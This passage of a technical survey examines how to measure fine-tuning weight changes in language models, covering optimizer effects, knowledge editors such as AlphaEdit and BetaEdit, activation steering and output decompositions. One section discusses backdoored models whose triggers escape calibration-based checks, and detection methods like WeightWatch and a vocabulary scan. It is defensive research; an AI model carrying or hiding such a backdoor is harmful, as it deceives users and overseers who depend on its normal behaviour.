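| Raw gradient | 10.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Raw gradient, tokens shuffled | 9.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| One Adam step | 5.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Total weight change so far | 6.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Sum of gradients so far | 10.8 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

On Wikipedia text, the leading directions' share of the raw gradient was 1.01 times their share of the input variance. Shuffling the tokens so that each output gradient was paired with another token's input made little difference, so the gradient's concentration comes from the inputs and not from how they are matched with the output gradients. Cancellation removed more than 90% of the combined length of the tokens' contributions, but it was about as strong inside the leading directions as outside. Summing the gradients, as plain gradient descent would, preserved the concentration, so the loss of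 concentration came from Adam.

This is good evidence about Adam in the first 128 steps, but weaker evidence about the released models. Adam brought the leading directions down to 0.31 times their share of variance for instruction training and DPO, but the released models are at 0.03 to 0.08, which leaves a further factor of about four to nine to explain. Ruscio and Thompson attribute it to the same effect over much longer training, but acknowledge that they didn't track it. In their short runs, the total change was about as concentrated as a single Adam step, so the loss of concentration wasn't building up as training went on. Over the last 15,000 steps of Pythia's pretraining, the ratio to a random change was 3.3, lower than in the Wikipedia run, but the data and settings also differed. Selective cancellation could also appear later, once the model has fitted the high-energy directions.

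### How the two findings fit together

The theorem and the Pythia measurements agree that, without an adaptive optimizer, gradients should produce a change that roughly follows the input energy. The optimizer explains why real changes depart from this, but not why the two papers reach such different conclusions about trained models, since ACTMat's models also used AdamW.

Much of the disagreement may come from the measure. A matrix can resemble C more than the identity does and still give the leading directions far too little weight. The Llama-3.2-3B instruct figures, with 3,072 inputs, show this if we assume for simplicity that ΔWᵀΔW has the same eigenvectors as C and that both are uniform within the leading 50 directions and within the rest. The cosine between ΔWᵀΔW and C is then 0.35, compared with 0.26 for the identity. The change therefore passes the test used for ViT-B/16, even though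 the leading directions' share of it is about 18 times smaller than their share of the activation variance. Centring makes less difference. For the late Pythia interval, the ratio to a random change was 3.3 with the mean subtracted and 3.5 without.

Differences between the models could also explain some of the gap. An image classifier with one narrow task may well differ from a chat model, and the language-model figures cover only the query and key matrices at a single layer. Computing size profiles for the ViT-B/16 models would show how much of the gap remains when the same measure is used for both.

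Whatever its accuracy, ΔWᵀΔW can't stand in for C when measuring the same ΔW. The weighted value becomes

tr(ΔW · ΔWᵀΔW · ΔWᵀ) = Σ σᵢ⁴,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of ΔW. No information about the inputs enters apart from what is already in the weight change. The changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both get the value 1, although their effects on the earlier two-input layer were 100 and 1. Dividing the sum by ‖ΔW‖_F⁴ gives the reciprocal of the participation ratio, one of the rank measures that Altaf tested. Weighting one fine-tune by another's ΔWᵀΔW isn't circular in this way, and it shows whether both act on the same input directions. But the estimate has no known scale, so the result isn't the size of an output change.

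### Principal directions of the weights

Some papers use "principal directions" for the singular vectors of the old weight matrix W. The right singular vectors are the input directions that W amplifies most or least, and they depend only on the weights, whereas the eigenvectors of C depend on the inputs. With W = diag(1, 10) and C = diag(100, 1), the second axis is the leading direction of the weights but the lowest-energy direction of the inputs. A change along the first axis is therefore orthogonal to the weights' leading direction, yet has the largest possible effect on the output for its Frobenius norm.

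In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answers, left the weight matrices' singular values almost unchanged and rotated their leading singular vectors only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. Reinforcement learning also changed each matrix's "principal weights", the largest entries of its low-rank approximation, less often than chance would predict.

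Zhu and colleagues argue that each reinforcement-learning step keeps the model's output distribution close to the previous one, that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the step away from directions where the loss is sensitive, and that bf16 storage hides the smallest changes. To test the role of the weights' structure, they rotated or permuted parts of two layers in Qwen3-4B without changing what the model computed. They then compared which weights changed in this run and in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to the level expected by chance in those two layers and stayed high everywhere else.

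Several of these results may have simpler explanations. A small weight change can rotate singular vectors only slightly, whatever the direction of the change. Large weights are harder to change in bf16, and principal weights are likely to be large. Zhu and colleagues reply that precision only amplifies the pattern, because the training software keeps its optimizer states in fp32. The rotation test doesn't settle this, since Adam's scaling and bf16 rounding also depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

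Later comparisons suggest that the contrast depends on the kind of fine-tuning. *ISO* (2026) measures how much of the weight change alters the singular values in two models trained from Qwen2.5-14B. For reinforcement learning, the amount was close to that for a random direction, which indicates neither strong avoidance nor targeting. For supervised training on another model's outputs, it was roughly 100 to 1,000 times higher. However, *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) examined 12 series of post-trained models and found that the share of a change that rescales singular values didn't cleanly separate supervised fine-tuning from reinforcement learning. The cosine between old and new singular values was above 0.9999 in every case, although a cosine ignores uniform rescaling and is barely affected by changes in the small values.

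These papers' findings about the weights' singular directions cannot replace a profile of the change along the eigenvectors of C. In OLMo-2, Ruscio and Thompson found that the leading singular directions of the old weights held 8.6 times as much of the supervised fine-tuning change to the query and key matrices as they would of a random change, while the leading input directions held only 2.0 times as much.

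## Judging whether a change in low-variance directions is harmless

If most of a weight change lies in directions where the inputs have little energy, its activation-weighted norm is small. Such a change may do nothing to the layer's output on the average calibration input, but it may change the output a great deal on an input that lies mostly along one of those directions.

### How far one input can depart from the average

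If C has an inverse, every input x satisfies

‖ΔW x‖² ≤ (xᵀC⁻¹x) · tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ).

To prove this, let dᵢ be row i of ΔW, written as a column. The change in output i is dᵢᵀx, which equals (C^(1/2)dᵢ)ᵀ(C^(−1/2)x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most dᵢᵀC dᵢ times xᵀC⁻¹x. The terms dᵢᵀC dᵢ sum to tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) over all outputs. The two sides of the bound are equal when every row of ΔW is a multiple of C⁻¹x, as in ROME's update for the key x.

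The factor xᵀC⁻¹x depends on the input and on C, but not on the weight change. For C = diag(100, 1), the inputs (10, 0) and (0, 10) have the same length, but their factors are 1 and 100.

| ΔW | Input | xᵀC⁻¹x | Mean squared effect | Bound | Actual squared effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (10, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 10) | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 10) | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 |

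The change (0, 1) has an activation-weighted norm of 1, yet it moves the output by 10 on the input (0, 10). For the change (1, 0), the bound on the same input is far too high, because the output doesn't move at all.

The factor averages n, the layer's input dimension, over the inputs that produced C. Here n is 2, so a factor of 100 is high, but in a layer with an input dimension of 4,096, a factor of 4,096 is ordinary. Because the average is n, at most 1% of the tokens behind C can have a factor above 100n, but nothing limits the factor on other text.

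Errors in estimating C also raise the factor on average. For Gaussian inputs with 4,096 coordinates and a C computed from 16,384 tokens, the factor for fresh text of the same kind averages about a third above n. GPTQ's damping lowers the factor, from 100 to 66 for the input (0, 10), which makes an unusual input look less unusual.

Anyone who has both ΔW and x can compute ‖ΔW x‖ directly, without the bound. The factor is more useful for choosing which inputs to test, because a small activation-weighted norm is weak evidence that the output changes little for inputs with a high factor.

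### What AlphaEdit promises

Some knowledge editors confine their changes to low-variance directions, so they are a good test of whether such changes are harmless. They build on MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once across several layers. MEMIT computes a ΔW to produce the right outputs for the new keys K₁, with a penalty on ‖ΔW K₀‖_F², where the columns of K₀ are keys for knowledge the model should keep.

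Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace this penalty with a projection:

1. Collect keys for 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts as the columns of K₀.
2. Find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keep those with eigenvalues below 10⁻² as the columns of a matrix U. The projection matrix is P = UUᵀ.
3. Use only updates of the form ΔW P. Choose the one that best fits the new facts, with penalties on ‖ΔW P‖_F² and on changes to the outputs for previously edited facts.

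If the kept eigenvalues were exactly zero, PK₀ would be zero, so (W + ΔW P)K₀ would equal WK₀. The layer's output would stay the same for every stored key, and the activation-weighted norm of the weight change over those keys would be zero. AlphaEdit claims to preserve existing knowledge in this way.

The edit can still work because the new fact's key has a component along the kept directions. A successful edit therefore shows that a change with almost no average effect can alter the model's answer about a chosen subject.

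The cut-off is an absolute number, so its effect depends on the scale of the matrix. Summing over 100,000 keys instead of averaging multiplies every eigenvalue by 100,000, so far fewer directions fall below the cut-off and are kept.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in batches of 100, using CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model prefers the new answer to the old one. Generalisation is the same share measured on rephrased prompts. Specificity is the share of neighbouring facts for which the model still prefers the correct answer.

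| Measure | Before editing | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 7.9% | 65.7% | 98.9% |
| Generalisation | 10.6% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit also kept the original performance on six general language tasks through 3,000 edits, while competing editors' scores were heading towards zero after 2,000. AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT in this test, but specificity still fell by almost 22 points, so the results don't support the claim that other knowledge stays unchanged.

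### Leakage that grows with the number of edits

In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) directly tested whether changes in low-variance directions are harmless. They define knowledge leakage as ‖(W + ΔW)K₀ − V₀‖_F, where K₀ contains the stored keys and V₀ = WK₀ contains the original outputs. This simplifies to ‖ΔW K₀‖_F, which is the activation-weighted norm on the stored keys times the square root of the number of keys.

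K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank, so no direction has exactly zero energy and the null space is only approximate. Over 2,000 successive edits to LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's, both with and without the penalty that protects earlier edits.

AlphaEdit can leak more than MEMIT because it no longer penalises leakage once the projection is in place. If every kept eigenvalue of C is below a threshold τ, then

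tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) ≤ τ‖ΔW‖_F².

With τ = 0.02, a total change with a Frobenius norm of 10 has a mean squared effect of at most 2, but at a norm of 100 the limit is 200. The protection therefore depends on the Frobenius norm of the accumulated change staying small.

Liu and colleagues then made up to 10,000 edits one at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction. All three methods in the table penalise changes to earlier edits.

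| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 300 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 96.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 5,000 | 87.1% | 0% | 89.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J | 300 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |

BetaEdit restores the leakage penalty inside the projected space. Every 1,000 edits, it also recomputes P from both the Wikipedia keys and the keys of earlier edits. On LLaMA3-8B at 5,000 edits, removing either part reduced efficacy from 89% to zero and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 59 to 10. On GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, removing either part lowered efficacy by less than one point. GPT-J's MMLU score was only about 25 even with both parts, so the exam could hardly reveal damage to its general knowledge.

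One limit of BetaEdit is that it attaches each edit to the last token of the subject. When Liu and colleagues used the last token of the whole prompt instead, a history-aware editor's efficacy on LLaMA3-8B after 300 edits was 54.7%, compared with 96.8% for the subject token. They attribute the drop to interference between edits, because many prompts end in the same word, such as "is". A common token like this probably also has a low kᵀC⁻¹k, so any edit there has to disturb ordinary inputs more.

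In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) trace AlphaEdit's problems to its projection P, which stays fixed while edits accumulate. P removes directions used by the Wikipedia keys but not those used by earlier edits. Lyu and colleagues measured the part of the earlier edits' keys that remained after projection, and its Frobenius norm grew several orders of magnitude larger than under EvoEdit. EvoEdit removes each batch's key directions from P before the next edit, and they report much better stability at up to 10,000 edits.

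Removing a direction for every key leaves fewer directions for later edits. A down projection in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 inputs, so 6,400 linearly independent keys would leave none. EvoEdit avoids removing a direction for every key by ignoring weak components, and Lyu and colleagues prove a bound on the error from ignoring them.

### An independent reproduction

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) ran the official code and got efficacy scores within half a point of the originals after 2,000 CounterFact edits. They then continued to 10,000 edits.

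| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

This measure only compares the new answer with the old one, so random guessing would score about 50%. All four models scored about that after 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. The drop at 5,000 edits may be the artefact instead. *BetaEdit* reports 95.9% for AlphaEdit on the same model after the same number of edits, using a stricter measure, though with a different batch size.

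The results on general ability are easier to interpret. LLaMA3-8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its scores on reading comprehension and safety-related refusals also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

Some damage may appear much earlier. At 2,000 edits, the edited models wrote incoherent text, even though their scores based on answer probabilities matched the original paper's. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the code that generates text, but replacing that code fixed only the unedited models' output. They couldn't establish whether the remaining incoherence came from the code or the edits.

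### How much the projection contributes

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked in *FisherEdit* whether AlphaEdit needs its projection. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they found that the projection matrix P was almost the identity, because only a few dozen eigenvalues exceeded the threshold.

A projection that removes 50 of 14,336 input directions leaves the other 99.7% unchanged, but this doesn't prove that the projection is weak, because those 50 could hold a large share of the input energy. Yang and colleagues provided better evidence by comparing results with and without the projection over about 1,000 edits. The curves for efficacy, generalisation and specificity nearly overlapped across most of the range of penalty strengths.

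The penalty on ‖ΔW P‖_F² mattered much more. At a strength of 10⁻⁵, updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and performance collapsed. At 10⁻⁴ there were large temporary spikes, and at 10⁻³ and above the updates stayed bounded.

Above that level, the penalty's exact strength made little difference. For strengths between 10⁻³ and 1, the average of the three editing scores varied by 0.8 points on Llama, 1.6 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.4 on Olmo-3-7B. The penalty therefore seems to work mainly by preventing runaway growth.

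Yang and colleagues also tried lowering the threshold so that the projection P removed more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply. The extra directions apparently contained information that the edits needed as well as information about other facts. This suggests that the inputs don't divide neatly into directions that store knowledge and directions that are free to use.

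The paper's own method replaces the projection with a penalty that is higher for weights to which the model's predictions are more sensitive. Its average score on Llama was 88.8, while AlphaEdit scored 87.7 at its published settings and 88.5 at the best penalty strength tested. The advantage over a well-tuned AlphaEdit was therefore only 0.3 points on Llama, but it was 1.9 points on Qwen.

The results of *FisherEdit* and *BetaEdit* are more compatible than they first seem. Protecting the Wikipedia keys by projection helped little across about 1,000 edits, but protecting earlier edits by projection became essential on some models after several thousand. In both papers' experiments, models failed when the weight change became very large. An activation-weighted norm measured early in the editing sequence would have given little warning of these failures.

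### Small differences between prompts

An edit in low-variance directions has to work when people phrase the question differently. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) argues that using C⁻¹ makes this harder. The paper studies edits that change several facts about one subject, such as a company's chief executive and headquarters. Models recalled the new facts when given the original statement but often failed when an instruction asked for the same facts.

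Let k be the key from the original statement, k′ the key from the rephrased prompt, and δ = k′ − k. The edit's contribution to the output differs between the two prompts by ΔW δ. On 200 samples with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues compared the length of this difference with the most random noise that could be added to the edited output while the model still answered correctly at least 90% of the time.

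| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Output difference, update with C | 26.1 |
| Output difference, C replaced by the identity | 17.4 |
| Tolerance, several facts about one subject | 23.3 |
| Tolerance, one fact | 92.9 |

The difference exceeds the tolerance with C but not with the identity matrix. For a single fact, an output difference of 26 would be well within the tolerance, so the argument applies mainly to edits that must satisfy several facts at once.

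The earlier ROME example with C = diag(100, 1) shows how C⁻¹ could cause the problem. ROME's update there was about (0.01, 0.99), whereas the update with the smallest Frobenius norm was (0.5, 0.5).

| Key in use | Added by ROME's update | Added by the smallest-norm update |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| (0.8, 1) | 1.00 | 0.90 |

ROME's edit is fragile if rephrasing the prompt changes the low-variance coordinate and robust if it changes the high-variance one. If prompt differences had a second-moment matrix proportional to that of the inputs, their mean squared effect would be proportional to tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ). ROME would then be the better choice because it minimizes this quantity.

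The proof in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* doesn't show which case is typical. It assumes that KᵀC⁻¹δ is close to zero, where K contains the edited keys. But ΔW δ is a matrix times KᵀC⁻¹δ, so the same assumption would make the output difference vanish. The measured 26.1 and 17.4 are better evidence, although replacing C with the identity also changes how strongly the method limits the size of the update.

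Liu and colleagues' method, RoSE, replaces C with the identity matrix and also fits each new fact to several phrasings. On instruction-style questions, its efficacy was 86.7%, compared with 75.5% for MEMIT-Merge, the best existing method they tested. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 63.3% for RoSE and 63.8% for MEMIT-Merge. Removing either component of RoSE reduced the gains, so dropping C accounts for only part of them.

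The RoSE paper concludes that C is redundant for protecting other facts because keys for different subjects are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.04 in one comparison. That may be enough to justify dropping C when editing a batch of facts about one subject. It is weaker support for dropping C over thousands of successive edits, because small overlaps can accumulate. The paper says RoSE isn't suitable for continual editing.

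### Triggers missing from the calibration data

In the editing studies, the changed keys are known, but the input that matters for a backdoor may not be. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, often a particular phrase, and then does something its owner didn't intend. If the calibration text doesn't contain the trigger, the activation-weighted norm of the weight change can be small even when the backdoor works.

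The factor xᵀC⁻¹x may be high at the trigger, but it need not be. A trigger can be an unusual combination of ordinary words, so the inputs to early layers might look normal.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) start from the weight change instead of a set of suspicious inputs. Their method, WeightWatch, takes the singular value decomposition of ΔW for every attention output projection and feed-forward down projection, and keeps the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from each matrix. Because the decomposition doesn't use C, a strong direction ranks near the top even if ordinary text rarely activates it.

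While the model runs, WeightWatch computes the cosine between each token's activation and these directions. It records the lowest and highest values seen in ordinary conversations and flags any input with a value outside that range. If the inputs are independent draws from the same source, the nth input sets a new minimum or maximum along a given direction with probability at most 2/n. For t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs.

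The method needs no examples from the fine-tuning data, but it does need ordinary traffic to set the ranges. Zhong and Raghunathan used the WildChat and UltraChat datasets for the backdoor tests, with these results:

| Training method | Trigger types | Completions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four of the five tested | 100% |
| LoRA | The remaining one, mtba | 66.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | Three | 93.3–100% |
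| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | One | 99.8% |

False-positive rates were below 1% throughout. Zhong and Raghunathan think the 66.7% result was low because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the calibration conversations. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with other words.

In tests on models that other researchers had trained to forget a topic, WeightWatch flagged 95.4% of completions about the forgotten topic in one model, 91.0% in another and 36.2% in a third. Its false-positive rate was at most 1.8%.

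One of their comparisons bears directly on activation-weighted measures. On five backdoored models trained by reinforcement learning, they also tried to detect triggers from the size of the difference between the two models' internal representations. With a 2% false-positive rate, this method caught 97% of triggered prompts in one model but only 12% in another. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% in all five. The size of the activation difference is therefore an unreliable sign that a trigger is present, and its direction can be more informative.

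WeightWatch can flag a trigger the first time someone uses it. For audits before release, Zhong and Raghunathan instead take a set of conversations and read those with the most extreme values along each direction. They state that this can't reveal a backdoor if no conversation in the set contains its trigger.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids that requirement by testing the whole vocabulary. The method runs only the trusted base model, to get an input vector for each token at the early layers, then measures how strongly the suspect model's weight change acts on each vector. Rare tokens count as much as common ones, so the set of inputs is very different from ordinary text.

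The raw scores are nearly useless because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the training data. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar compares each token's score with the mean and spread of that token's scores across several clean fine-tunes of the same base model. After this correction, the top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

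The models are small and the task is artificial. The trigger makes a model agree with a wrong answer suggested by the user. A search that finds nothing also doesn't prove a model has no backdoor. But the result is good evidence that a change can leave a clear trace in the weights that is detectable without a sample of the triggered behaviour.

The backdoor may not depend on that trace. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the trigger still succeeded 97% of the time. In further tests, no block of four consecutive layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were. Seeing the same behaviour after undoing a change in a few layers therefore doesn't show that the change is harmless, because other layers may be able to produce the behaviour without it.

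### When to report the plain norm as well

The Frobenius norm limits the effect on inputs that the calibration data missed:

‖ΔW x‖² ≤ ‖ΔW‖_F²‖x‖².

Unlike the bound with xᵀC⁻¹x, the Frobenius bound stays finite when x lies in a direction with no measured energy. If C = diag(100, 0.0001), ΔW = (0.1, 1) and x = (0, 10), the actual squared effect is 100, the bound based on C is about 1,000,000, and the Frobenius bound is 101.

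For a layer with RMSNorm and folded gains, every input has a squared length of almost exactly n, the input dimension. The effect of a weight change on any single input is then at most √(n/ρ) times its root mean squared effect on the calibration data, where ρ is the ratio to random. When n is 4,096, this limit is 64 for a ρ of 1 and 320 for a ρ of 0.04. A lower ratio to random therefore allows a larger effect on unusual inputs relative to the average. This limit uses the Frobenius norm of the weight change, and using the spectral norm instead gives a tighter limit. The down projection's inputs have no fixed length, so calculating a limit there requires choosing a maximum length first.

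It is reasonable to report the activation-weighted norm alone only when the calibration data covers the inputs that matter and the ratio to random is about 1 or higher. Otherwise, the Frobenius norm should be reported too. It should always be included for a model from an untrusted source, a model open to arbitrary users, or a model that has undergone a long series of edits. During such a series, it is worth recording the norm of the total change after every batch of edits.

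If the weighted norm is small but the Frobenius norm is large, the next step is to rule out rounding noise and then measure ‖ΔW x‖ on more varied inputs, such as rare languages, code, unusual formatting and single tokens from across the vocabulary. If a layer's output changes by 1% on calibration text but by 40% on a few strange tokens, the report should include both figures and list the tokens.

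## Separating constant shifts and effects inherited from earlier layers

A weight change can add the same vector to a layer's output at every token, or a vector that varies between tokens. The activation-weighted norm combines both effects, but it leaves out output changes caused by different inputs from earlier layers. Two decompositions separate these effects.

### The mean and the variation around it

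Substituting C = Σ + μμᵀ into the trace formula gives

tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) = ‖ΔW μ‖² + tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ).

The vector ΔW μ is the average change in the output, a shift that applies at every token. The second term is the mean squared distance of the individual changes from that average. Computing both terms requires storing only the mean input μ in addition to C, which adds n numbers to the n² in C.

If ΔW = diag(0.1, 1) and C = diag(100, 1), the mean squared effect is 2. In all three cases below, x₂ is 1 or −1 at random and the mean square of x₁ is 100, but the effect divides differently in each.

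| x₁ | μ | ‖ΔW μ‖² | tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | (10, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 14 or 2, equally often | (8, 0) | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| 10 or −10, equally often | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |

The entry 0.1 in the first row adds 1 to the first output for any input text, so subtracting a constant would undo it. The change in the second output varies in sign from token to token, so subtracting a constant can't undo it.

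A constant shift can make a model favour a topic, a tone or a format even in replies to unrelated prompts. A change that varies with the input can store a fact about one subject or respond to a trigger without affecting other text. A nonlinear function in a later layer can turn a constant shift into one that varies with the input. If the function sets negative numbers to zero, for example, adding 1 to −5 leaves the output at 0, but adding 1 to −0.5 raises it from 0 to 0.5.

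The effect of a constant shift also depends on the layer. Attention takes the inner products of one token's query with other tokens' keys and turns them into weights that add up to 1. Adding the same vector to every key changes all of a query's inner products by the same amount, which leaves the weights unchanged. (The cancellation is not exact in Llama and Qwen models, which rotate keys according to position.) Because the weights add up to 1, adding the same vector to every value adds that vector in full to the output of attention.

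Even a random weight change can have a large constant part, whose expected share is ‖μ‖²/tr(C). In the first row of the table, the expected share is 99%, so the measured share of 50% is low.

The split also depends on which tokens go into the average. If a change adds 1 to an output on prose and −1 on code, the average over equal amounts of both is zero, and the whole effect counts as variation. It is therefore best to compute μ separately for each kind of text, and to treat the first token separately because of its massive activations.

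### When a weight change acts like an activation shift

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works out when steering can replace a weight change. The analysis starts from the feed-forward step, W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) and h is the step's input.

For small changes, changing the gate and up weights adds ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h to the outputs of those projections, and these terms then pass through the rest of the MLP. Steering the input by Δh adds W_g Δh and W_u Δh in the same places. Changing the down-projection weights adds another term, ΔW_d m. Steering before the MLP produces no corresponding term, but adding a vector after the MLP can supply it.

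The vector that must be added to a layer's output to match a weight change generally differs from token to token. If the same vector must be used for every token, the best choice is ΔW μ, which leaves a mean squared error of tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ). This constant vector matches the weight change exactly on the calibration data only if that error is zero.

In experiments on six tasks, Adila and colleagues steered at the end of every block. With a trained low-rank function of the activations, average accuracy was within 0.2–0.9 points of full fine-tuning. With one trained vector per block, it was 1.7–4.7 points lower than full fine-tuning, depending on the model. The largest drop was from 77.1% to 65.3%, on a task with long nested lists.

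Constant shifts can therefore do much of what fine-tuning does on such tasks. But the researchers trained those vectors directly, so the result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning works mainly through constant shifts. The theory is also a first-order approximation, so it may fail for large changes.

### Reading the average shift after narrow fine-tuning

The average change in a model's activations can reveal what it was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned to have a known property. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned to give bad advice on medicine, extreme sports or investing. Another six had learned to play a game in which they hide a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.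 The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 general texts unrelated to the fine-tuning.
2. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's residual-stream vector at the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's.
3. They averaged these differences over the texts, which gave one vector per position.
4. They turned each vector into words. One method inserts it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, then looks at the tokens the model predicts. The other adds a scaled copy at every token while the fine-tuned model writes.

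At the most informative position, 20–80% of the top 20 predicted tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Steering the cat-loving model turned a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist into something about "cozy cat coffee".

To test how much the vectors reveal, Minder and colleagues asked GPT-5 to work out the purpose of each fine-tune. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the answer got the broad purpose roughly right.

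| Information given to GPT-5 | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of the average differences | 82% | 24% |
| The same, plus 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts to both models, no readings | 39% | 1% |

The shift also affects the models' predictions. In three models, the researchers replaced the activation along the average difference with the original model's value. This made all three worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and two better at predicting general text. The general-text result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, is hard to interpret because replacing other directions also disrupted the model. The researchers think the shift is a form of overfitting, because every training document shares a topic and a model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time.

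As this predicts, mixing in unrelated text weakened the shift. With 40,000 fine-tuning documents, adding one general text for every ten documents made the trace much weaker. With equal numbers of both, GPT-5 no longer averaged above 2 in any setting. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no readable trace. Not finding such a shift is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned something specific.

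These vectors are total differences in the residual stream halfway through the model, so they combine the weight changes in all earlier blocks with the effects of altered inputs and don't isolate ΔW μ for any single layer. They also don't measure the shift's share of the mean squared difference. A shift can be easy to read even when it is small compared with the changes that vary between texts.

### What remains after removing the mean

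*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) studies the remaining variation. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and recorded the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' residual streams at each token of held-out examples, then subtracted the mean difference and computed principal components. The table gives the share of the remaining variance that the top component explains.

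| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference between sentences | 78.7% | 32.6% |
| Calling software tools | 74.8% | 17.7% |
| School maths | 68.0% | 17.2% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 89.3% | 20.3% |

A share of 79% means that most of the variation around the mean lies along one line, with different tokens moving along it by different amounts and in opposite directions from the mean. It doesn't indicate a constant shift, because the mean has already been subtracted. A few tokens with massive activations could produce the same pattern, and the sample includes all token positions, so the analysis is worth repeating without those tokens.

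Chopra interprets the contrast between layers as broad shifts early on and more distributed changes later. That is plausible, but layer 22 also comes after 15 more blocks, all with changed weights, and the separate effects of those blocks could add up to a more varied difference.

The total difference also grows with depth. For the inference task, the cosine between old and new activations fell from 0.996 at layer 7 to 0.960 at layer 22. For vectors of equal length, these cosines correspond to differences of 9% and 28% of that length. Finding how much of the 28% comes from any one layer requires the second decomposition.

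### A layer's own part and the inherited part

Let x be a layer's input in the old model and x′ its input in the new model at the same token of the same text. The change in the layer's output is

W′x′ − Wx = ΔW x′ + W(x′ − x).

The first term is the layer's own part, which is zero if its weights didn't change. The second is the inherited part, which would remain even if the layer had been frozen during fine-tuning. Earlier layers include those in the same block, so the down projection inherits changes from the gate and up projections.

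One can also write the change as ΔW x + W′(x′ − x). Both versions are exact, but they differ in which part includes the cross term ΔW(x′ − x). If a layer's only weight rises from 2 to 3 and its input rises from 10 to 12, its output rises from 20 to 36.

| Inputs used for the own part | Own part | Inherited part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model's | 1 × 12 = 12 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 16 |
| Old model's | 1 × 10 = 10 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 16 |
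| Average of both | 1 × 11 = 11 | 2.5 × 2 = 5 | 16 |

The cross term here is 2. The own part includes all of it in the first row, the inherited part includes all of it in the second, and each part includes half in the third.

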